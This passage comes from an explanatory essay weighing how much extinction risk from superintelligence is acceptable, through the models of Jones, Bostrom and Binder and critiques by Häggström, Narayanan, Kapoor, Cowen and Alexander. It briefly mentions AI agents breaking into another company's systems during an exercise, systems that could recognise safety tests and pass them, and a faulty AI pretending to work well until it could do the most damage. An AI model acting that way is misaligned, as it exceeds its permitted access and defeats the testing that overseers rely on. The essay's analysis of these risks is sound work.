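If a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption and everything else in their calculation stays the same, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore poor evidence that only tiny risks are acceptable. Their broader conclusion, that the answer is extremely sensitive to risk aversion, agrees with Jones's.

They also calculate when a planner should accept AI that is *certain* to cause extinction later. In the main case, the planner should accept it if extinction is at least 196 years away. At a 3% discount rate, a loss that far off counts for 0.28% of the same loss today, so certain extinction in 196 years is as acceptable as a 0.28% chance of extinction now. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the discount rate.

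### Paying for better odds

All these calculations treat the risk as fixed, but people can spend money to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones applies the same value of life to that spending decision. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

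In his main case, the risk of extinction within ten years is 1%, and spending could remove half of it. The best policy would be to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, even if future generations count for nothing. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67% and raise the odds of survival from 99:1 to almost 150:1.

The weak point is Jones's assumption that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, because there is little evidence for any such figure. When he varied this and his other assumptions at random in 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved little. There is a strong case for spending much more than the world does now, but not for any exact percentage.

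### Aaronson's 2%

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, gave his own limit in 2023. His "Faust parameter" is the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he recalls saying it might be as high as 0.02. At that value, his break-even odds are 49 to 1 if the only alternative to catastrophe is getting the answers. That is close to Jones's 52 to 1 for 10% growth when γ is 3, though Aaronson was considering knowledge rather than wealth and did not calculate his figure.

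Some readers mistook the 2% for his estimate of the danger. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, which also happened to be about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in *saving* humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

When γ is 2 or 3, odds of 1 to 1 would not be enough in any of Jones's main results. Even the most favourable case needs 2.3 to 1. But Aaronson considers a different benefit, in which AI prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened. That gain is as large as the loss, so benefit and harm cancel out when their probabilities are equal.

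AI could have a 2% chance of saving humanity only if humanity faced at least a 2% risk without it. Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century far above 2% even without AI, counting nuclear war, climate change and ecological collapse, but he also writes of survivors huddled around a fire, so he doesn't only mean extinction. Growiec and Prettner estimate that humanity could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years if natural disasters were the only threat, and that nuclear and biological weapons cut this by a factor of ten to a hundred. Starting from 300,000 years, that leaves 3,000 to 30,000, or an extinction risk of roughly 0.3% to 3% a century. Even at the top of that range, AI would have to prevent most of the danger to have a 2% chance of saving humanity this century. Growiec and Prettner also point out that AI could make nuclear war and engineered diseases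 more likely.

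## How do present deaths and the option of waiting change the answer?

Aaronson compared the danger from AI with the dangers humanity faces without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a similar comparison for individual people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and nearly everyone alive now will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously. For them, never building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, isn't safe either. But people could also wait to build it until they know how to make it safer.

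### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom prefers to compare AI development to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics sometimes do. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a slowly growing risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health.

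His simplest calculation allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. With a risk of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

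(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

The loss is 40 years and the gain is 1,360, so the break-even odds of success are 1 to 34. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the gain would be 20 years, the break-even odds would be 2 to 1, and the highest acceptable risk would be one third.

In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he picked the 1,400 figure somewhat arbitrarily. He also says the 97% is the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and that he doesn't mean such a risk is acceptable. Most people don't simply maximise their expected years. Few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged.

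To allow for this, Bostrom later makes extra years count for less in a longer life, using a risk aversion γ of 0.26 applied to years of life rather than to money. Someone with that preference would need a 60% chance of heads to accept the coin flip, and the 97% limit would fall to about 93%. The 0.26 comes from health economics, where researchers ask people about ordinary lifespans, so it may be a poor guide to how people would choose between 40 years and 1,400.

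Another reader asked who would get the treatments. If only a tenth of people did, and everyone else lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk would be 77%. But the other nine tenths would face the same risk without gaining any extra years, so no risk would be worth taking for them.

### How long is it worth waiting?

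A heart patient may do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon. Similarly, each year of delay in launching advanced AI gives researchers time to make it safer, but some people who could have benefited from it die that year.

A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model counts only life after the launch. Suppose 2.5% of people die each year, so people have an average of 40 years left. The risk of a fatal launch starts at 20%, and safety research lowers it at a continuous rate of 0.2 a year, or about 18% over a full year. At the start, the risk is falling by 0.2 × 20%, or 4 percentage points a year. Waiting also means that the 2.5% of people who die each year lose an 80% chance of a successful launch, an average loss of 0.025 × 80%, or 2 points a year. The reduction in risk is larger than this loss, so waiting is initially worthwhile.

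As the risk falls, there is less of it left to remove, so another year of waiting gains less. Gain and cost are equal when the risk P satisfies

0.2 × P = 0.025 × (1 − P), which gives P = 0.025 ÷ 0.225 = 11.1%

The risk takes ln(20 ÷ 11.1) ÷ 0.2, or about 2.9 years, to fall that far.

| Years of waiting | Risk of a fatal launch | Chance of being alive at launch | Chance of living through a successful launch |
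|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 16.4% | 97.5% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.8% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 88.2% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 60.7% | 60.4% |

Bostrom's full formula also counts the value of the years people live before the launch, which lengthens the wait in this example slightly, to 3.1 years.

A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the risk at which to launch. If the risk started at 90% instead of 20%, the wait would be about ten and a half years, and people would still launch at 11%.

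The exact launch date makes little difference to an individual. Waiting three years instead of launching at once improves their chances by less than three percentage points. Waiting ten years instead of three lowers their chances by about seven points, but it cuts the risk of extinction from 11% to under 3%.

The assumed death rate is also too high for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The assumed rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million. Most people die late in life, so an average of 40 years left doesn't mean that one person in forty dies each year. The model therefore makes the first few years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are. With a death rate of 0.75%, people should wait until the risk is 3.6%, which takes about eight and a half years. The wait should be a little shorter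 than that, because the people alive today will get older in the meantime.

The best date also depends on a person's age. For an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year, the same rule gives a limit of 23%, so this person should want a launch today, when the risk is 20%. For a 20-year-old whose yearly chance of dying stayed at 0.07%, the limit is about 0.35% and the wait is about 20 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable also have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch.

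### Why very slow progress favours an early launch

The longest waits come from middling rates of safety progress, as a selection of results from Bostrom's model shows.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
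| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes only half a percentage point of risk but loses 2.5% × 50%, or 1.25 points, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If the risk falls by 99% a year, it drops to 0.5% within a year, and waiting longer can remove very little more. If it falls by 10% a year, the first year removes 5 points, and later years keep removing enough to justify more waiting.

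So launching at a 50% risk of extinction can be the best choice in the model *because* people are bad at making AI safer, but this result changes easily with the assumptions. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait in the same case (a 50% risk falling by 1% a year) rises from zero to 29 years, because the distant centuries of a very long life then count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls back to zero. Adding the risk aversion of 0.26 raises it to 4.4 years. All of these assumptions are reasonable, and no forecast of AI could show which one is right.

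### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system, because they can then study it directly, look for faults under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow after that, as the easy gains run out.

In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years remove almost half of the risk, and the following five years remove less than a quarter of what remains. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

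These pauses all end exactly when research moves from one stage to the next, so their lengths mostly reflect guesses about when progress slows down. The 1.3-year pause would also lower a starting risk of 50% only to about 26%, so launching would still be very dangerous.

When Bostrom also lets people choose how fast to develop the system, the best plan is often to build it quickly and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the model, faster development makes the finished system more dangerous only by leaving less time for safety research. Ord's worry about bigger jumps between systems is a reason to doubt this assumption, since developers would learn less from weaker systems along the way.

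The plan also requires a system to be harmless until someone launches it, but Bostrom admits that there may be no single moment of launch. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 did so during an exercise, so a dangerous system could still do harm if it were kept in the laboratory for another year.

A pause would also need someone to enforce it. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome kind is one where the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. A government could impose a longer pause, but it might exempt the military, which would push AI towards weapons. If American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries could agree to stop large training runs for a fixed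 time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

He lists many ways a pause could backfire:

- If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters.
- Development may move to secret programmes or less careful countries.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- A temporary ban may become permanent, since the people in charge are rarely very old or ill and may always prefer to wait a little longer.

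These are all plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. They are better reasons to design a pause carefully than to reject one.

### Could people live longer without superintelligence?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Their companion page to the book, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, responds to the argument that people will die because of the delay. They would like humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. In the meantime, they say, medical research could continue, and narrow AI could speed it up. Doctors could also preserve the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine could revive them. They add that delay causes no extra deaths if a rushed superintelligence would kill the same people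 anyway.

The charge of a false choice applies to Bostrom's 97% calculation but not to his timing models, which are about when to launch. Those models support a long wait for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, the full formula gives a wait of about 15 years. The risk at launch would still be nearly 19%, which Yudkowsky and Soares would never accept.

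Their point about medicine is a bigger problem for his numbers. If treatments developed without superintelligence lowered everyone's risk of death to the 0.07% a year that Bostrom expects from success, the best wait in the simplified example would rise from three years to about 20. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a long delay, even before it arrived, if people could see it coming. If they were confident that the death rate would drop by 90% in five years, they would expect a 50-year wait to lead to about as many deaths as a 9.5-year wait at today's death rate, because 5 + (45 × 0.1) = 9.5.

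A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom shows what a breakthrough in longevity research would change but doesn't estimate how likely one is. The criticism is fair, because his main tables assume that death rates stay constant until superintelligence is launched. Bostrom replies that longevity research has been slow so far and that expensive treatments would be hard to distribute worldwide. He adds that AI might speed up the research before anyone builds superintelligence, which he takes as another reason to pause late rather than early.

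Several commenters also mention preserving bodies or brains. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already work well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. If everyone did, and half of those preserved could later be revived, half as many people would die permanently during each year of waiting, and the wait in the simplified example would double to about six years.

### Do people who don't exist yet count?

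These waiting times all assume a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who already exist count. On an impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people also count.

Bostrom made his name partly with arguments that take the impersonal view. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing humanity's future. If humanity could flourish for another billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10 million of those years on average, which would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

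Häggström finds it very uncharacteristic of Bostrom to leave future generations out of the new paper. He also objects that the models measure how long and how well people live, but not what they want. Bostrom does discuss people's wishes for each other, but he expects them to roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Häggström answers that this covers only people alive today, and that he also cares about people who haven't been born.

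Häggström doubts that ordinary people want anything like what the models recommend. If someone asked them what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he doesn't think they would say 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess rather than a survey result. But Bostrom doesn't have a survey on this choice either, and the health studies he relies on asked about much smaller stakes. (Häggström also criticises him for ignoring consent.)

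Bostrom told commenters with similar complaints that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament", and that working out what each part implies is useful. Häggström had already called the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion after publishing it.

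Working out what one moral view implies is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom states the restriction clearly. He is less careful when he calls the surgery comparison the appropriate one, because he doesn't add that it depends on the person-affecting view. A failed operation kills one patient, while a failed launch would also kill the patient's children and prevent every later generation from existing.

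Someone who cares mostly about people alive today could still reject an early launch if they give even a little weight to future generations. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people who think only of themselves is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up 10% of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years. The longer wait lowers the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

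The same commenter found a second problem in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% live 1,400 years is then as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the first option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the second is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have children. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even when the totals are the same. The distinction is reasonable, but his models don't include it.

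### Other dangers that AI might remove

On the impersonal view, launching can still be better than waiting, because humanity might die out from other causes in the meantime. An aligned superintelligence could reduce that risk by helping to prevent wars and counter engineered diseases. In a 2021 model that Bostrom summarises, Damon Binder weighs the yearly risk of extinction from other causes against the one-time risk of launching. In his model, people should launch once the yearly percentage increase in their chance of success is no greater than that yearly extinction risk.

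This is the same rule as in the three-year example, with the yearly risk of extinction in place of the yearly risk of death. If the launch risk again starts at 20% and falls at a rate of 0.2 a year, the results are:

| Yearly danger while waiting | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (an individual's death, in Bostrom's model) | 11% | 3 years |
| 1% (extinction) | 4.8% | 7 years |
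| 0.1% (extinction) | 0.5% | 18 years |
| 0.01% (extinction) | 0.05% | 30 years |

The last row matches a risk of about 1% a century, which is within the range that Growiec and Prettner's estimates imply. Even at that risk, the wait is only 30 years. The 10 million years was the longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point of safety, but there is no reason to wait longer than a few decades if research removes nearly all the risk in that time.

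The two moral views differ most when safety research is slow. If the launch risk falls at a rate of only 0.01 a year, someone who counts only present people should launch at once, at a risk of 20%. With an extinction risk of 0.01% a year from other causes, someone who takes the impersonal view should wait about 300 years.

Binder's rule assumes that a successful launch ends the other dangers for good. Applying it also requires an estimate of how dangerous the waiting period would be, which may depend on AI itself. Bostrom thinks systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous by helping people build biological weapons or by provoking a major war. That would favour a shorter wait. But if narrow AI improved people's defences against disease and cyberattack, the danger would fall and a longer wait would make sense.

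### Finding out before it is too late

The basic timing models set a launch date in advance, as if nobody would learn anything before then. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption, society learns more about a technology's dangers over time. If the harm is irreversible, this makes waiting more valuable, because people who haven't launched yet can still act on what they learn.

The value of testing before launch depends on whether developers could repair a flaw they found. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and a year of testing would reveal it for certain. With a death rate of 2.5% a year, launching now gives a person an 80% chance of a very long life. Testing first and launching only if the system is sound lowers that chance slightly, to 78% (0.975 × 0.8). But if developers could repair a flawed system in two more years, testing first would raise the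 chance to about 97%. On the impersonal view, the test is worthwhile even if nobody can repair the flaw, because it removes a 20% risk of extinction in exchange for a one-year delay.

Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual approach suits harms that start small. A government can let banks use a new system before hospitals do, and halt the rollout if something goes wrong. The approach would work less well for a system whose first serious failure affected the whole world.

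Bostrom adds imperfect tests to his model. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Developers run a new test each time their work cuts the risk by a fifth, and the system fails it with a probability equal to its current risk. They should launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and keep working to reduce the risk if it fails. In the scenario with the 70%, 25% and 5% rates, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. If the last rate is 10% instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15% to 17%.

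Such tests can reliably detect very dangerous systems but don't distinguish well among the rest. A system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, compared with 51% for a system with a 20% risk and 73% for one with a 10% risk. Three passes would therefore be strong evidence that the risk is not 80%, but only weak evidence about whether it is 10% or 20%. In the simplified example, the choice between launching and waiting depends on that difference.

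Real tests could be even less informative, because a dangerous system that recognised them might pass as often as a safe one. Bostrom notes that even a good test is of little use unless the people in charge are willing and able to delay the launch when the system fails it.

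## Is expected value a sound guide when the probabilities are guesses?

Bostrom's timing models and break-even odds can't settle a decision without an estimate of the risk, and for AI nearly every such estimate is a guess. Some critics conclude that governments shouldn't use these estimates at all. Others object to the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value, because it lets tiny probabilities dominate the decision or because it can favor risking everything.

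### Can anyone justify the estimates?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on estimates of existential risk from AI, because governments owe people a justification before restricting what they may build. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they think all three fail for extinction by AI.

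Insurers use induction, which means estimating from similar past cases. Their estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% depending on which other drivers they compare them with, but it is still accurate enough to set a premium. Forecasters have tried comparing AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

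Deduction starts from a theory of how something works. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency depends on size, so they can calculate how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it.

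That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. In the 2022 tournament that produced the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each must answer about a hundred million for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher on a standard measure.

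The number is that large partly because so few of the questions concern rare events. A contest only about rare events would be much quicker. Suppose someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If those forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened, so if none did, the forecasts would look too high. But skill at predicting coups or earthquakes might not carry over to AI, so the contest still wouldn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

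This is a strong case against treating "5%" as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader objects in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks whether those policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

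A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit of benefit and could prevent a catastrophe that would cost 200. It is worth having if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. A government that rejects it after weighing its costs and benefits is acting as though the reduction were smaller than that. Officials only need to judge whether the reduction is above or below this threshold, so estimates of 1 and 10 points lead to the same decision. The unreliability of the estimates matters most when credible ones fall on both sides of the threshold, as they often do for AI.

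### Cowen's agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen distrusts the estimates for a broader reason. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would bring when their use began, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks that long arguments about the future make people gloomier, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that keeps working. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

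Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens wanted, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. Someone could list a hundred things they might want, such as fuel, trade, religious converts or killing everyone, but this wouldn't make the probability that they want to kill everyone 1%.

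Alexander doesn't think past cases settle the matter either. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a risk close to zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, and says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, which suggests a risk close to 100%.

Alexander is right that ignorance is no argument for going ahead. Cowen isn't consistently agnostic either, since he predicts in the same essay that the good from radical technological change will considerably outweigh the bad. But Alexander is wrong that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50% chance. That is the principle of indifference, and the probability it gives depends on how people divide up the possibilities, which was his own complaint about the list of a hundred.

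Cowen's better argument is that people can't choose to keep the world as it is, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending whatever anyone does. He expects that if America waited, it would get a "more Chinese" version of the same problem. He also thinks AI could help with other existential risks. These forecasts may all be true, but a person who relies on them is no longer a radical agnostic.

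### Pascal's mugging

Even people who accept rough probabilities may worry about very small ones. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of an eternity in heaven, however small, makes it rational to believe in God. Yudkowsky described a similar problem with finite stakes in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he would lose, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more days.

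In other versions the mugger threatens to harm vast numbers of people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests that a firm policy of ignoring blackmail deals with the threat, but that policy doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. In the debate about AI, the threat corresponds to the argument that any chance of AI destroying trillions of future lives, however small, is enough reason to stop, and the reward corresponds to the argument that any chance of AI creating trillions of blissful lives is enough reason to build it immediately. Both arguments use the same arithmetic, so anyone who accepts it in one case has to accept it in the other.

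*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a solution that keeps expected value. The mugger points to one far-fetched reward for giving up the wallet, but there are equally far-fetched rewards for keeping it. Perhaps another magician will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days *because* he refused. If Pascal has no reason to think either story more likely, they cancel out, and he should keep his wallet.

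A risk can legitimately be cancelled out only by an opposite possibility that is just as likely and just as large. Hiller and Hasan don't let people ignore a risk merely because it is small. A single car journey has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a smaller chance of making it better, so some expected harm remains. The chance that the mugger knocks Pascal out during any particular quadrillionth of a second is also minute, but stepping away lowers all of those chances, and no opposite possibility offsets that reduction.

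The balance has to be very exact, because if Pascal thinks the reward is even 2% more likely when he pays than when he refuses, paying still gains him about 2 of the 100 expected days, which is worth more than the wallet. Such a balance is believable only when there is no real evidence for either story. Hiller and Hasan add that the mugger's request is evidence against him, since someone with magical powers would have little need for Pascal's money.

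The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is harder to dismiss. He asks a stranger in a pub for a pint, and he appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions will affect it, rather than claiming magical powers. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of these chances cancel out too, but they don't show how.

An estimated risk of several percent, unlike a tiny one, matters even without astronomical stakes. Häggström (2025) calculates in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of relying on the calculation when the odds are so small. At 5%, the figure is 400 million, not counting future people.

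A baseless story can't offset a 5% risk either. That would take comparably good reasons to think that *not* building AI carries a similar risk. Engineered diseases that AI could help to stop may be one such reason, but whoever relies on them has to show how large that danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare arguments that count every person who might ever live to Pascal's wager, and the comparison is fair. But they accept that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would imply drastic policies if the figure were sound. They object that nobody has justified it.

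One person's influence on a 5% risk may still be tiny. If an engineer's work lowers the probability by one in a billion, that saves about eight lives in expectation. The change is small because one person can do only a little about a large problem, as with a single vote or car journey. That doesn't make the danger as far-fetched as the mugger's magic.

### Staking everything

In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) reprints part of his interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison for fraud. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing. When Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead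 to "an enormously valuable existence".

He was right by expected value, since each round turns one Earth into 1.02 on average. The difficulty is clearer with better odds, such as a 60% chance each round of doubling everything and a 40% chance of destroying it. Each round then multiplies the stake by 1.2 on average, so ten rounds give 1.2¹⁰, or about six times the starting value. But the chance of surviving all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The average is high only because surviving all ten rounds multiplies the stake by 1,024.

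In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Alexander compares this with Kelly betting, in which gamblers who can bet repeatedly at favourable odds stake only part of their money each time, so that a loss leaves them something to bet with. In a double-or-nothing game, the right share to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 0.6 − 0.4, or one fifth.

| Share staked each round | Average after ten rounds | After six wins and four losses | Chance of losing everything |
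|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.2 times the start | Nothing | 99.4% |
| Half | 2.6 times | 0.7 times | None |
| One fifth | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | None |
| One twentieth | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | None |

Six wins in ten is the most likely result, and staking one fifth does best when it happens. Staking half gives a higher average return, but after six wins in ten the gambler has less money than at the start.

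Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets as long as people can recover from the losses, as they mostly did from leaded petrol and thalidomide. He would have built far more nuclear power, even if that had meant another Chernobyl or two. But he thinks developing a technology that could destroy the world is betting everything. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, they probably end up with some accidents and a lot of cheap energy. If they try ten like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone survives is 1 in 1,024.

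The Kelly rule doesn't refute expected value. It maximises the expected *logarithm* of wealth, which suits someone who values every doubling equally. On that scale, losing everything is infinitely bad, so no prize could justify risking it. But if each win really doubles the value of the world, someone who cares only about expected value should keep betting.

*Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends that conclusion. Its writer thinks people underestimate the prize. Doubling the population wouldn't come close to doubling everything of value. That might take a world where nobody ages and almost nobody suffers. After a few wins, the world might be so good that no further prize could double its value, and then even someone maximising expected value would stop flipping.

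One commenter doubts that expected value is a sound guide, citing a paradox from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas in which each round has a 99.9% chance of success. Refusing such a good bet seems timid, but anyone who accepts it 5,000 times has less than a 1% chance of surviving. The commenter has no better rule, but isn't confident enough in expected value to wager the universe on it. That seems sensible, because a mistake about the rule would be as permanent as losing the bet.

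Repeated bets are a good model of AI only if the danger keeps coming back. If one launch decides everything and success ends the danger for good, a 60% chance of survival stays at 60%. The gamble may still be terrible, but comparing that 60% with the break-even odds is enough to tell.

Companies release new models repeatedly, and Häggström points out that someone who accepts a 2% risk of extinction for one release would presumably accept it for the next one, and for competitors' models too. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 35 releases. A single decision that sets a rule, such as allowing any release with a risk below 2%, can therefore commit people to the whole series.

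The total would be much lower if the releases had a common cause of failure, as with the six companies that might share a flawed training method. It would stay at 2% if any fatal flaw appeared at the first release. But if the flaw only becomes dangerous in more capable models, surviving the early releases is little evidence that later ones will be safe.

### Maximin and precaution

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when they are guesses. If building AI could lead to extinction, and the worst possible outcome of not building it were another century of ordinary disease, maximin would rule out building it. A strict version of the precautionary principle would too, because it forbids anything potentially catastrophic until someone shows that it is safe.

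Neither maximin nor strict precaution can settle the choice if humanity could also die out without AI. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% with AI and 0.1% without it. The worst outcome is the same either way, so maximin ranks the two options equally, and it would still do so if the risks were 90% and one in a billion. Strict precaution forbids both options, though people have to take one of them. One could instead choose the option with the lower chance of extinction, but that relies on the guessed probabilities that maximin was meant to avoid.

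Precaution also goes wrong when people consider only one danger. Alexander quotes Aaronson's argument that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s drove up its cost, which made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and helped cause today's climate crisis. Alexander agrees about nuclear power but thinks other technologies fail in limited and predictable ways, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage.

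A milder kind of precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. Häggström wants AI developers to show convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit freedom. When the evidence is this poor, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose, so assigning it largely decides the policy. Häggström's version seems better for a step that nobody could reverse, and Narayanan and Kapoor's for ordinary products, where a government can act after the first signs of harm.

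### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

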